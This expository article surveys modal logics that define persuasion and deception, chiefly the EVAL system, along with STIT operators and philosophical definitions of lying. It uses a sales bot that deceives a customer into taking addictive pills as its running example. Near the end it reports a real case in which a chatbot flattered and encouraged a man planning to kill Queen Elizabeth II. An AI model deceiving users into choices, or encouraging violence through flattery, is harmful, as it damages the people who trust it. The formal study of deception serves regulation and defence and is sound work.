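# Modal logics of persuasion and deception: how formal accounts define deceiving someone into a choice

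## What does a logical definition of deception have to settle?

Modal logics of persuasion and deception are formal languages for describing how one agent, which may be a person or a computer program, changes what another agent believes. Some also describe how this changes what the other agent does. Logicians and artificial intelligence researchers have been building these languages since the late 1990s. In most of them, deceiving someone roughly means getting that person to believe something the deceiver believes is false. People who accept this rough definition still disagree about how to make it exact, and their disagreements affect which acts count as deception.

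*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) uses a short story. John has back pain and searches websites that give medical advice and also sell drugs. A bot messages him, offering a remedy at a fair price that it says will take away all his pain and that he can use as long as he likes without becoming dependent. John buys the pills and starts taking them. The pills are addictive, with serious consequences for his health, and the bot knows it. When John's wife Ann finds out that the pills are dangerous, she removes them from the closet, and John takes no more.

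Both the bot and Ann change what John does, and both know what they are doing. Only the bot deceives him. It leaves his options as they were and changes his beliefs about them, which makes its act persuasion; the act is also deception because the bot knows that what John comes to believe is false. Ann leaves his beliefs about the drug alone and takes away the option of swallowing it. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation. (They also call words like "persuader" and "mental state" convenient shortcuts, since their main interest is in artificial agents.)

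Small changes to the story change the answer. If the bot had been honestly wrong about the drug, John would have bought the same pills and suffered the same harm, but the bot would have persuaded him without deceiving him. If John had closed the page, the bot would only have tried to deceive him. Ann's case is also less clear than it looks, because the story leaves open what John thinks when he finds the closet empty. If he concludes that he has run out, and Ann meant him to, she has deceived him too, even though she said nothing.

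Researchers have formalized deception for several practical reasons. Bonnet and colleagues want to support regulation, because automated systems increasingly try to steer people's choices with messages that serve someone else's economic or political interests, and regulators must be able to identify the exchanges that need limits. In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) note that Arcol, a language for messages between programs, allowed only sincere contributions, so nobody could rely on it for negotiation or electronic commerce. They also expect some artificial liars to be useful, such as a care robot that does not tell a patient the truth. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, starts from the problem of trust in open systems, where programs can enter and leave freely and designers cannot assume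 that all of them are honest.

### Worlds, arrows and false beliefs

John's case depends mostly on what somebody takes to be true, which ordinary propositional logic cannot express. It has basic sentences, such as *p* for "the pill is addictive", and connectives, such as ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). Modal logic adds operators that attach to a sentence. If *i* is the persuader (here the bot) and *j* is the persuadee (John), then Bⱼp means "John believes that the pill is addictive" and Kᵢp means "the bot knows that the pill is addictive". Operators can stack, so KᵢBⱼ¬p means "the bot knows that John believes that the pill is not addictive".

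When are such sentences true? The usual answer goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, the founding text of the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). A possible world is a complete way things might be. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true at each, and an accessibility relation for every agent, which one can draw as arrows. An arrow of John's from world *w* to world *v* means that, if *w* is how things are, John considers *v* possible. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give a truth condition that, for John's beliefs, comes to this:

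Bⱼφ is true at *w* exactly when φ is true at every world that John's arrows reach from *w*.

Here φ stands for any sentence. The condition for knowledge has the same form, with knowledge arrows in place of belief arrows.

A model of the pill example needs only two worlds. The pill is addictive at *w*, the actual world, and not addictive at *v*. After reading the message, John no longer considers *w* possible, so his arrows run from *w* to *v* and from *v* to itself. The only world he considers possible at *w* is therefore *v*, where the pill is not addictive. So Bⱼ¬p is true at *w* although ¬p is false there, which means John has a false belief. This can happen because none of his arrows leads from *w* back to itself.

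The bot can tell the worlds apart, so its only arrows go from *w* to *w* and from *v* to *v*. At *w* it knows that the pill is addictive and that John believes otherwise. At *v*, the only world John considers, the bot knows that the pill is not addictive. John therefore believes that the bot *knows* the pill is not addictive, so the diagram represents his trust in the seller as well as his mistake about the drug.

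Many logicians use the system KD45 for belief. Its name lists its axioms, and apart from K each axiom matches a condition on the arrows:

- K: an agent who believes "if φ then ψ", and believes φ, also believes ψ. This holds however one draws the arrows.
- D: an agent never believes a contradiction. At least one arrow leaves every world.
- 4: an agent who believes something believes that they believe it. Where two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too.
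- 5: an agent who does not believe something believes that they do not. If one world has arrows to two others, those two have arrows to each other.

John's arrows meet all of these conditions. The usual logic for knowledge is S5, which keeps K, 4 and 5 and adds axiom T (whatever an agent knows is true). T requires an arrow from every world to itself, so an agent can never rule out the actual world. D follows from T.

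*Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) describes a single agent's situation by which world is real and which worlds the agent considers possible. With two worlds, KD45 allows six situations, because there are three non-empty sets of considered worlds and two candidates for the real one. S5 includes axiom T, which requires the real world to be among those considered, so only four situations remain. In the two that T excludes, the agent is certain and wrong. John is in one of these, so a logic of deception needs something weaker than S5 knowledge to describe the victim.

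The agents in these models reason far better than people do. Axiom 5 assumes that whenever agents do not believe something, they are aware that they don't. And because agents also believe every logical truth, K makes them believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and Sakama and colleagues list it among the important limitations of their own system. Suppose, for example, that the packet names the active ingredient in small print, John reads it, and he already believes that this ingredient is addictive. A seller might well count on him not to conclude that the product contains something addictive. In a KD45 model he always draws that conclusion, so the model cannot represent this familiar way of misleading a customer.

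### What philosophers disagree about

The logicians borrow their definitions of deception from philosophy, because this machinery doesn't supply one. Several draw on James Mahon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to someone else that the speaker believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A 1977 article by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defines deception much more broadly and distinguishes eight forms of it. Their definition includes causing or merely allowing someone to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to gain a true one, even unintentionally.

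| Does the definition require... | Lying (traditional) | Deceiving (traditional) | Deceiving (Chisholm and Feehan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| an effect on the other person? | No | Yes, a false belief | Yes, but ignorance is enough |
| actual falsity? | No | Yes | Yes, if the effect is a belief |
| that the agent thinks it false? | Yes | Yes | No |
| a statement? | Yes | No | No |
| intention? | Yes | Yes | No |
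| harm? | No | No | No |

**Success.** Heidenreich imagines an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who happens to be a skilled carpenter and sees through the lie. The agent has deceived nobody, because "deceive" is a success verb and "lie" is not. A logician can define lying using only what the speaker says, believes and intends. A definition of deceiving has to describe what the hearer believes afterwards and connect that belief to something the deceiver did, so it needs a way to express cause and effect. My two-world diagram of John doesn't represent causes, and would look the same if he had got his false belief from a magazine.

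Definitions disagree about what counts as successful deception. Suppose John already believed the pills were harmless, began to have doubts, and the bot reassured him. Chisholm and Feehan would say the bot deceived him, even though it gave him no new belief, and later definitions in Mahon's entry allow for such cases. Mahon does not think that keeping someone ignorant is also deception, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. If it were, Ann would arguably deceive John just by keeping him from learning where the pills are.

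A definition of deception has to settle whether what the deceiver gets someone to believe must be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is untrue. By bad luck Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definitions, Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was. Heidenreich's conditions for deception require the deceiver to believe the claim is false but don't require it to be false, so by those conditions Ibbieta did deceive them. In a modal logic, the answer can depend on whether the definition uses a knowledge operator or a belief operator. If the deceiver must *know* that φ is false, then φ is false by axiom T, whereas a definition that requires only *belief* allows φ to be true.

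A definition also has to settle whether someone can deceive another person about a matter on which he has no opinion. Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Some philosophers say that he deceived her, because he did not believe what he got her to believe, but Mahon does not find the case compelling.

Lying requires words or other conventional signs, but people can also deceive without them, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Chisholm and Feehan add that a speaker lies only if he thinks the hearer is justified in taking his statement as sincere, so that the lie is a breach of faith. They hold that a man does not lie if he falsely tells a robber demanding his money that he has none. The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that, on this view, a notoriously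 dishonest person could never lie to people he knows distrust him.

If deceiving someone doesn't require a statement, a definition has to settle whether any other means counts. Andrew might make Ben believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, or by writing a book that purports to prove they exist. Several philosophers hold that only the book would deceive Ben, because only then does his belief rest on evidence that Andrew produced. Heidenreich makes such evidence a condition of deception. To express this condition, a logic needs more than an operator that means "Andrew brings it about that Ben believes this", which covers both the surgery and the book. Heidenreich also requires that the deceiver address the person deceived. Mahon does not, so on Mahon's account a gangster who knows that the FBI is tapping his phone can deceive the agents while talking to a friend.

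A definition has to settle whether deception must be intentional. Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan allow that people can deceive unintentionally in this way, while many other philosophers say that Steffi only misled him. It is not obvious what would show that a sales bot has an intention. Instead of intention, some of the logics require that the deceiver knowingly cause the belief.

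**Harm.** The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius defined a lie as a falsehood that wrongs the hearer by violating their right to judge freely, so comforting a sick friend with a falsehood is not a lie. Few philosophers have followed him. Chisholm and Feehan think that every lie violates a right of the hearer, but leave this out of their definition. Bonnet and colleagues also leave harm out of their definition of deception, and distinguish kinds of deception by how the deceiver views the consequences. In their example of benevolent deception, an atheist philosopher persuades credulous citizens that good conduct will take them to heaven, so that they behave well. The philosopher deceives the citizens just as the bot deceives John, but expects the false belief to do them good.

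## How can one logic describe actions, beliefs and preferences together?

John buys the pills because a message has changed his beliefs and because he wants to be rid of his back pain. To describe his case, a logic has to cover what agents do, what they know and believe, and what they want. Bonnet and colleagues combine all of these in one system, Epistemic Volitional Action Logic (EVAL). Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, had already described how one agent's choice can determine another's. But their logic marked some choices as rational without representing the beliefs and preferences that would make them rational.

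### The vocabulary

EVAL has a finite set of agents and a finite set of action names, including *skip*, which means doing nothing. At each step, all agents act simultaneously, and each performs exactly one action. A joint action δ specifies what each agent does. For example, the bot might send its message while John and Ann skip. ε denotes a finite sequence of joint actions, and a history is an infinite sequence of them.

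Besides ordinary sentences such as "John has the drug", the language has these formulas:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| occ(ε) | The joint actions in ε are about to occur, in that order |
| plausᵢ | Agent i considers the current history plausible |
| goodᵢ, badᵢ, neutralᵢ | The current history is good, bad or neutral for i |
| □φ | φ is true on every history that passes through the present moment |
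| Kᵢφ | i knows that φ, whatever i chooses now |
| [δ]φ | If δ is what happens next, φ is true afterwards |

The operator □ expresses historical necessity, meaning that nothing anybody can still do would make φ false. Its partner ♦φ means that φ is true on at least one history through the moment. Xφ ("next") means that φ will be true after the joint action that is about to occur. Two abbreviations connect agents to their actions:

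choose(aᵢ) = some joint action in which i does a is about to occur

can(aᵢ) = ♦choose(aᵢ)

choose(aᵢ) describes what i does, and can(aᵢ) describes what i could do. The longer forms, choose(ε, aᵢ) and can(ε, aᵢ), describe what i does or could do after the sequence ε ends.

Kᵢ stands for ex ante knowledge, which is what an agent knows independently of its current choice. While the bot could still keep quiet, it does not know ex ante that a message will go out. Given that it chooses to send one, it does know. EVAL has a defined operator for this second kind of knowledge:

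Kpostᵢφ = for every action a, if choose(aᵢ) then Kᵢ(choose(aᵢ) → φ)

An agent performs only one action at a time, so only one of these conditions matters at any world. If the bot sends the message, the formula means that φ is true in every world that the bot cannot rule out and in which it sends the message. The other agents' actions may still differ between those worlds. Bonnet and colleagues call this ex post knowledge, which can confuse readers from game theory. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, use the game theorists' term, "ex interim", and keep "ex post" for what agents know once everyone's choices have been revealed.

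Under this definition, agents always know which action they are doing, since Kpostᵢchoose(aᵢ) is true whenever i does a. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to the same feature in an earlier logic by Lorini and others. In their example, Ethan, a member of a bomb squad, activates the fail-safe mechanism in one of two detonators that he cannot tell apart. If Ethan always knows which action he has chosen, he can never excuse himself by saying that he mixed up the detonators. A modeller can avoid this problem in EVAL by giving both acts the same name and letting the effect depend on which detonator Ethan is holding, which he may not know.

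Belief needs no operator of its own:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(plausᵢ → φ)

An agent believes φ when φ is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out and also considers plausible. After reading the message, John cannot rule out that the pill is addictive, because it is addictive, but he doesn't consider it plausible. The definition lets him have a false belief about the pill even though whatever he knows must be true. It also ensures that an agent believes everything it knows.

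### Worlds that carry histories

In the two-world diagram of John's mistake, a world fixed only which basic sentences were true. A world in EVAL also includes the history that starts there. Worlds whose histories start from the same point make up a moment, and a moment with several worlds has an open future. Lorini and Sartor's models have the same arrangement, with each world being the intersection of one moment and one history. □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world of the same moment.

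At each world, an agent's information set contains the worlds the agent cannot rule out. "Cannot rule out" is an equivalence relation, so every world belongs to its own information set, and any two worlds in the same set have the same information set. Kᵢφ is true at a world when φ is true at every world in agent i's information set there. A plausibility function assigns every world 1 or 0 for each agent, and a utility function assigns it 1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad).

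Bonnet and colleagues explain these three values by supposing that every agent likes one thing and dislikes another. A history is good for an agent who gets the first and avoids the second, bad for an agent who misses the first and suffers the second, and neutral in the two mixed cases. This is very coarse. If John likes being free of pain and dislikes being addicted, a painless life with addiction and a painful life without it are both neutral. The models don't enforce this reading, however, and when Bonnet and colleagues apply the logic to John, they stipulate that a history is bad for him exactly when he is addicted.

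Other logics use richer scales. Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, distinguishes desire, strong desire, conditional desire and preference, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) combines choices with expected utility. Bonnet and colleagues chose three values to keep the system simple, but these are enough to compare the best or worst outcomes that an agent expects from its options, and EVAL defines a rational choice by that comparison.

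### Five constraints

So far, a model can contain agents who don't know what they are able to do, or who believe contradictions. Five constraints rule out such agents, and each constraint has a matching axiom.

| Constraint | Requirement | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If each agent could do its part of δ after ε, they could all do their parts together | IndepAgt: if ♦choose(ε, aᵢ) for every agent i, then ♦choose(ε, δ), where δ combines those actions |
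| C2 | If i can do a after ε, i can do so at every moment that i cannot rule out | KnowCan: can(ε, aᵢ) → Kᵢcan(ε, aᵢ) |
| C3 | If i can do a after ε, then i does a after ε in some world of i's information set | ExAnteKnow: can(ε, aᵢ) → ¬Kᵢ¬choose(ε, aᵢ) |
| C4 | i has the same information set at every world of a moment | MomDetKnow: Kᵢφ → □Kᵢφ |
| C5 | i considers at least one world in the information set plausible | NormBel: ¬Kᵢ¬plausᵢ |

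C1, the independence of agents, means that no agent's choice can take away an option that another agent has at the same step. EVAL shares this condition with most logics of this family. Ann can remove the pills without breaking this rule, because she only takes away an option that John would have had later.

C5 gives beliefs their consistency. Together with the equivalence relation behind knowledge, it makes belief obey KD45.

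C2 implies that each agent knows what everybody could do, now or at any later step. Bonnet and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as an agent's perfect knowledge of the actions it can choose, but the sequence ε includes everybody's actions. Suppose that the joint action δ can happen now. Agent i will do something after it, say a, so the sequence "δ, then i does a" is possible, and by C2 it is possible at every moment that i cannot rule out. Then δ itself must be possible at all of those moments. The same argument works for longer sequences, and because information sets are symmetric, it also works in reverse for joint actions that cannot happen. So John knows everything that Ann and the bot could do. He may not know what the drug does to him, but he must know that his wife is able to hide it.

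C4 has the most important consequence for persuasion: whatever an agent knows ex ante is already settled.

Kᵢφ → □φ

To see why, suppose that Kᵢφ is true at a world w, and take any world v in the same moment. By C4, i has the same information set at v as at w. Since v belongs to i's information set at v, it also belongs to i's information set at w, so φ is true at v. This holds for every world in the moment, so □φ is true at w. The same result follows from the axioms, since MomDetKnow takes Kᵢφ to □Kᵢφ, and □φ follows because whatever is known is true.

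By contraposition, nobody can rule out ex ante anything that could still happen. C3 is therefore redundant, because any action that i can perform occurs in some world of the present moment, and every such world is in i's information set. An agent who still has a choice also never knows ex ante what it is going to do, because if Kᵢchoose(aᵢ) is true, so is □choose(aᵢ), and i has no alternative to a. So anyone formalizing what a persuader knows has to be careful about which knowledge operator each premise uses.

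There is still a good reason for C4. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen criticize the earlier logic by Lorini and others because it allows an agent to know something ex ante that it would not have known if it had chosen differently, even though ex ante knowledge is supposed not to depend on the choice. They point out that the formula Kᵢφ → □Kᵢφ, which is an axiom of EVAL, is not valid in that logic. In EVAL, John's beliefs at any one moment are also the same whichever history he is on. A persuader's act can therefore affect his beliefs only at the next moment, which is why "next" appears in the definitions of persuasion and deception.

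### What a joint action does to a model

When a joint action δ occurs, the model changes in four ways:

1. Every world in which δ was not about to occur drops out, and it drops out of everyone's information set.
2. In the worlds that remain, the history moves forward by one step.
3. Basic facts change according to rules that the modeller writes for each action. If Ann hides the pills, "John has the drug" becomes false. Where one agent's action would make a fact true and another's would make it false, the fact stays as it was.
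4. Plausibility stays the same for an agent who still has at least one plausible world left. If an agent has none, all the remaining worlds in that agent's information set become plausible.

Utilities do not change, because they belong to whole histories.

A model with three worlds illustrates the last rule. John has pills in the closet and does nothing for now, while Ann either leaves the pills there or hides them. All three worlds belong to the same moment, so John cannot rule out any of them.

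| World | Now | Next | Plausible to John before | Plausible to John after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Ann leaves the pills | John takes one | Yes | (gone) |
| w₂ (actual) | Ann hides the pills | Ann says nothing | No | Yes |
| w₃ | Ann hides the pills | Ann tells John why | No | Yes |

At first John's only plausible world is w₁, so he believes that Ann will leave the pills alone and that he will take one next. Then Ann hides them, which rules out w₁, and w₂ and w₃ both become plausible. He now believes that he will not take a pill, and he has no opinion about whether Ann will explain herself.

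If John had instead considered both w₁ and w₂ plausible at the start, w₂ would have remained as his only plausible world, and he would have believed that Ann was going to keep quiet. Bonnet and colleagues call the reset a drastic revision. The model has only two grades of plausibility, so it can't represent which of his implausible worlds John would have fallen back on first.

The reset protects C5. Public announcement logic also deletes worlds to model a trustworthy public statement. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), this deletion always preserves the properties behind axioms T, 4 and 5. It may not preserve the property behind D, which keeps beliefs consistent, because an agent can lose every world it considered possible. One remedy in that article is to allow only announcements that are compatible with what every agent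 already considers possible. EVAL must handle surprises, so it resets the agent's plausibility instead.

Every agent observes joint actions in EVAL, just as with public announcements. Once Ann has hidden the pills, John's information set contains only worlds in which she hid them, so he cannot find the closet empty and conclude that he has run out and that Ann never touched the pills. He draws that conclusion in the version of the story where Ann also deceives him, so EVAL's update cannot represent a deception that depends on a secret act.

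The bot can deceive John even though he sees everything it does, because he doesn't see whether the drug is addictive. A model with four worlds in two moments shows how. The drug is addictive throughout one moment and harmless throughout the other, and in each the bot can either recommend it or stay silent. John cannot rule out any of the four worlds, but he considers all of them plausible except the one where the bot recommends an addictive drug. He therefore has no opinion yet about whether the drug is addictive. When the bot recommends it, the two silent worlds are eliminated, and the only plausible world left is one where the drug is harmless, so John comes to believe that it is. His trust in the bot was part of the plausibility function from the start, since "suggest" is only the name of an action and has no content.

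John still doesn't know anything new about the drug, and in EVAL the bot's recommendation could not have given him such knowledge. C2 makes the recommendation possible at every moment that John cannot rule out, so no joint action removes a whole moment from his information set. John therefore cannot come to know an already settled fact by watching an action that does not alter it. This limit is not a problem for a theory of deception, which is about belief. However, it also means that an honest doctor who recommends a harmless drug can give John a true belief about it but no knowledge.

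### Seeing to it that

A definition of deceiving also has to connect the victim's belief to something that the deceiver did. EVAL borrows its way of doing this from STIT logic, whose name comes from "sees to it that". The simpler of two operators is named after Brian Chellas. For a single agent it comes to this:

[i cstit]φ = for the action a that i performs, □(choose(aᵢ) → φ)

In words, i does something that guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do at the same time. Bonnet and colleagues also define it for groups, using the group's combined action. Traditional STIT logics identify an action only by its result, whereas EVAL also names the means. EVAL can therefore distinguish a bot that gets John to stop taking the pills by messaging him from one that does so by cancelling his order.

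Chellas's operator gives agents credit for too much. In the three-world model, John does nothing at the first step on every history. Ann's hiding the pills "guarantees" this in the sense of the definition, so she sees to it that he does nothing, although she had no influence over it. By the same reasoning every agent sees to it that two and two make four. Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, is the source of the usual remedy, which adds that the result must not be inevitable:

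[i dstit]φ = [i cstit]φ ∧ ¬□φ

At w₂, Ann deliberatively sees to it that John does not take a pill at the next step. He takes none on either history where she hides the pills, but he takes one at w₁, which was still possible. She does not deliberatively see to it that he does nothing *now*, because that was going to happen anyway. Lorini and Sartor argue that any reasonable concept of action needs this second condition, because an agent has not brought about φ if φ would have happened no matter what.

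The word "deliberatively" is a little misleading, because the definition doesn't require the agent to deliberate. The second condition, that φ was not inevitable, is also weaker than an ordinary causal claim. If i guarantees φ and φ was not inevitable, then i had another choice that would not have guaranteed φ, but φ might well have come about after that choice too. Suppose the bot's message guarantees that John will believe the drug is safe, but he would very probably have read the same thing in a magazine if the bot had sent nothing. The bot still deliberatively sees to it that John believes the drug is safe, as long as some history exists on which he doesn't come to believe it.

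In EVAL, an agent knows φ ex post only if the agent's own choice guarantees φ. Suppose that i does a and knows φ ex post. Then Kᵢ(choose(aᵢ) → φ) is true. Since ex ante knowledge implies necessity, as shown earlier, □(choose(aᵢ) → φ) is also true, which is what [i cstit]φ requires.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object to this property in models by John Horty and Eric Pacuit, where ex ante knowledge also implies necessity. In their bomb example, two squad members, Luther and Benji, each have to cut a red or a green wire at the same instant. In such models, Luther can't know which wire Benji is going to cut as long as Benji is able to cut either one, even though one may want to say that he does. In EVAL, too, Luther can at most believe it, however good his reasons are. Likewise, a bot that predicts its customers' choices with near-perfect accuracy can't know what they will choose as long as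 they have a choice.

### Axioms and complexity

Bonnet and colleagues list axioms for EVAL and state that they are sound and complete. Soundness means that everything one can prove from the axioms is true at every world of every model, and completeness means that everything true at every world of every model has a proof. They print no proof of the theorem, but the axioms make the route to one fairly clear. A group of them, the reduction axioms, exist to get rid of the operator [δ]. The one for knowledge is:

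[δ]Kᵢφ ↔ (occ(δ) → Kᵢ(occ(δ) → [δ]φ))

The left side describes what i will know after δ. The right side describes what i knows now about what will be true if δ occurs, and [δ] now stands in front of a shorter formula. Other axioms move [δ] further inwards until it reaches a basic formula and is eliminated. For example, "after δ, i will know that this history is good for John" becomes "if δ is about to occur, i already knows that the history is good for John if δ occurs". The axiom for plausibility encodes the reset by making a world plausible to i after δ if i had believed that δ would not occur, or if i had considered δ possible and the world was already plausible.

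Repeating these steps turns every formula into an equivalent one without [δ], so a completeness proof only has to cover the part of the language that describes a single unchanging model. According to the *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* article, completeness proofs for public announcement logic work the same way.

An EVAL formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model. Bonnet and colleagues conjecture that checking satisfiability is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. They show that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, because EVAL contains the standard logic of knowledge for several agents, which is already known to be that hard. To show that the problem is in PSPACE, they sketch a translation into a logic of programs, but they leave the proof to future work.

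Results for related logics are mixed. Satisfiability for public announcement logic with several agents is PSPACE-complete, so adding updates need not increase complexity. But *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) proves that satisfiability for Chellas's operator with two or more agents is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. This does not refute the conjecture, because agents in that logic can have any number of choices, while EVAL's agents choose from a fixed finite list.

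### Agents who miss nothing

EVAL's agents are logically omniscient in both knowledge and belief. They know every theorem of EVAL, including the five constraints. So John knows that Ann knows what she can do, and that she knows the same about him. This assumption is easier to accept for the bot than for a human like John.

Fernandez Davila, Longin, Lorini and colleagues give up this symmetry in *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning*. Each agent has a belief base, which is a list of formulas. An agent *explicitly* believes the formulas on its list and *implicitly* believes whatever follows from them. The human being persuaded has only explicit beliefs, while the machine also has implicit ones and can work out all the consequences of what it believes. The machine looks for a sequence of statements that will add the right formulas to the human's list. In the paper's main example, it persuades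 a user that a certain sport is ideal for her, so that she forms the intention to take it up.

Such a model can handle the customer who misses what the small print implies. The customer's list contains the name of the ingredient and the fact that it is addictive, but not the conclusion, and the machine can take this into account when it plans. The computations are also easier, because satisfiability for the fragment that Fernandez Davila and colleagues use is NP-complete. However, the model covers a much narrower range of actions. The machine is the only agent that acts while the plan runs, and it only supplies information, so the model can't represent the example of Ann and her closet.

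## How is persuasion defined, and when does it fix a choice?

Bonnet and colleagues define persuasion in EVAL by stacking four operators:

Persuades(i, j, φ) = Kpostᵢ [i dstit] X Bⱼφ

From right to left in the formula, Bⱼφ means j believes φ, and X places that belief at the next moment. [i dstit] means i's action guarantees the belief and the belief was not inevitable. Kpostᵢ means i knows all this, given the action it has chosen. So the bot persuades John that the pills are harmless if it knows that its message will make him believe this and that he might not have believed it otherwise.

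The claim φ may be true or false, and the persuader i may or may not believe it, so an honest doctor and a fraudulent bot can both persuade John that a drug is safe. The persuader must know that the act will work. If the bot cannot rule out that John distrusts it, it doesn't count as persuading him, even if he believes what it says. Bonnet and colleagues describe persuasion as intentional, but their formula requires only this knowledge.

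Bonnet and colleagues point out that i can also persuade j to keep an existing belief, though EVAL's update rule allows this only in a rather odd situation. Suppose John already believes that the pills are harmless, and no action can change whether they are. If he thought the next event might happen, the worlds he still finds plausible afterwards were all plausible before, so the pills are harmless in all of them and he keeps his belief. He can lose it only if an event surprises him and resets what he finds plausible. The bot can therefore persuade him to keep the belief only if he might have been surprised in this way had it acted differently. For example, the bot's usual Monday reminder counts as persuasion if John is certain that it will come and silence would surprise him into thinking the pills might be addictive.

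### Guaranteed beliefs and likely ones

Suppose that Ann is in the room when the message arrives. She could say that the pills are addictive, and John would then not believe the bot. Because she could do this, the bot does not persuade John under this definition, even if she keeps quiet and he fully believes the message. To persuade him, the bot must guarantee his belief whatever the others could do at that step, however unlikely they are to do it. John's own options count too. If he could close the page at that step and would then lack the belief, the bot does not persuade him.

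But if Ann can only speak one step later, her warning makes no difference, because X covers only the next step. Whether the bot persuades John can therefore depend on whether the modeller treats the message and the possible warning as simultaneous, which seems wrong.

Most real persuasion only makes a choice more likely. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents running on three small language models for their positions on controversial claims, exposed them to persuasive arguments, and asked again immediately and after eight unrelated exchanges. No rhetorical tactic worked every time on any of the models. With GPT-4.1-nano, the agents changed their position and kept the new one in 63 to 69 percent of trials, depending on the tactic, compared with 52 percent in a baseline without one. With Llama-3.1-8B, every tactic did worse than the baseline.

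EVAL can represent this kind of uncertainty in two ways, and neither counts as persuasion. A modeller can treat chance as another agent, whose move decides whether the argument convinces. The message then doesn't guarantee the belief, so [i dstit] fails. Or the modeller can give some persuadees a hidden trait that makes them receptive. The message does guarantee the belief in those people, but the persuader doesn't know who they are, so Kpostᵢ fails. Under this definition, an advertiser who knows that three in ten readers will believe a claim, but not which three, has persuaded nobody. This is a serious gap in a definition meant to help regulators, because mass advertising works this way.

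The definition also misses cases where several people persuade someone only by acting together. If John would believe ten fake reviews but not nine, then under it none of the ten reviewers persuades him. EVAL has a group version of [i dstit] that could be used to define persuasion by a group, but Bonnet and colleagues define persuasion only for a single persuader.

In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) replace all-or-nothing belief with a strength between 0 and 1 for each claim. Supporting claims raise it, attacking claims lower it, and an agent comes to believe a claim when its strength passes a threshold. Their example is a real conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. With a threshold of 0.3, the man's belief that the killing is his purpose starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8 after the chatbot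 calls the idea wise. It drops to 0.4 when he asks why, and returns to 0.8 when the chatbot tells him how well trained he is. These numbers come from the model, since nobody measured the man's beliefs. The model describes gradual persuasion much better than EVAL does. However, the arguments fully determine the strengths, so it doesn't include the probability that an argument will work.

### Where the new belief comes from

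Since "suggest" is only the name of an action, EVAL itself does not connect the bot's message with harmless pills. Bonnet and colleagues add the connection as a premise. John already believes that if the bot suggests the drug, taking it will end his pain without making him addicted. When the message arrives, he learns that the bot has suggested the drug and draws the conclusion. He treats the message as a sign of the drug's effects.

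It follows that an agent in EVAL can form a false belief only if it was already wrong. Let w be the actual world and δ the joint action that occurs there. Suppose that after δ, agent j falsely believes φ.

1. j believes φ, so φ is true in every world that j finds plausible after δ. It is false at w, so w is not one of those worlds.
2. If δ had eliminated all of j's plausible worlds, the reset would have made every remaining world plausible, including w. So there was no reset.
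3. Without a reset, plausibility stays as it was. So j already found w implausible before δ.

In symbols:

X(Bⱼφ ∧ ¬φ) → ¬plausⱼ

So before the act, j already falsely believed that if δ happened, φ would be true afterwards. John, for example, believed that if the bot recommended a drug, the drug was safe. A deceiver in EVAL exploits this kind of misplaced trust, turning a false conditional belief into a false unconditional one.

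The result also applies to earlier moments, because an update can make an implausible world plausible, by a reset, but can't make a plausible world implausible. So if w is implausible to John now, it was implausible to him at every earlier moment in the model. If he had initially regarded the actual history as plausible, no series of messages could have given him a false belief. For example, a swindler can't build trust from nothing by being honest for a month, unless the victim believed from the start that a month of honesty is a sign of good faith.

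Step 2 also implies that everything j believes is true right after an event that j was certain would not happen. A phone scammer who claims to be from your bank and says that thieves are emptying your account relies on shock. But in EVAL, if you had been sure that no such call would come, the shock would make you consider every possibility you cannot rule out, including that the caller is a thief. The reset therefore makes surprised people far harder to fool in EVAL than they are in reality.

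*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) also traces deception to an assumption about how claims relate to facts, but lets that assumption change. The principle comes from the historian Baruch Halpern's advice to read the boasts of Assyrian kings by asking what minimal deed could have given rise to each claim. For example, "I conquered Egypt" might be based on a raid on a border post. In the formal version, the listener assumes a relation between true states and the states a speaker would declare in each of them. On hearing a declaration, the listener concludes that the truth is one of the states that could have led to it.

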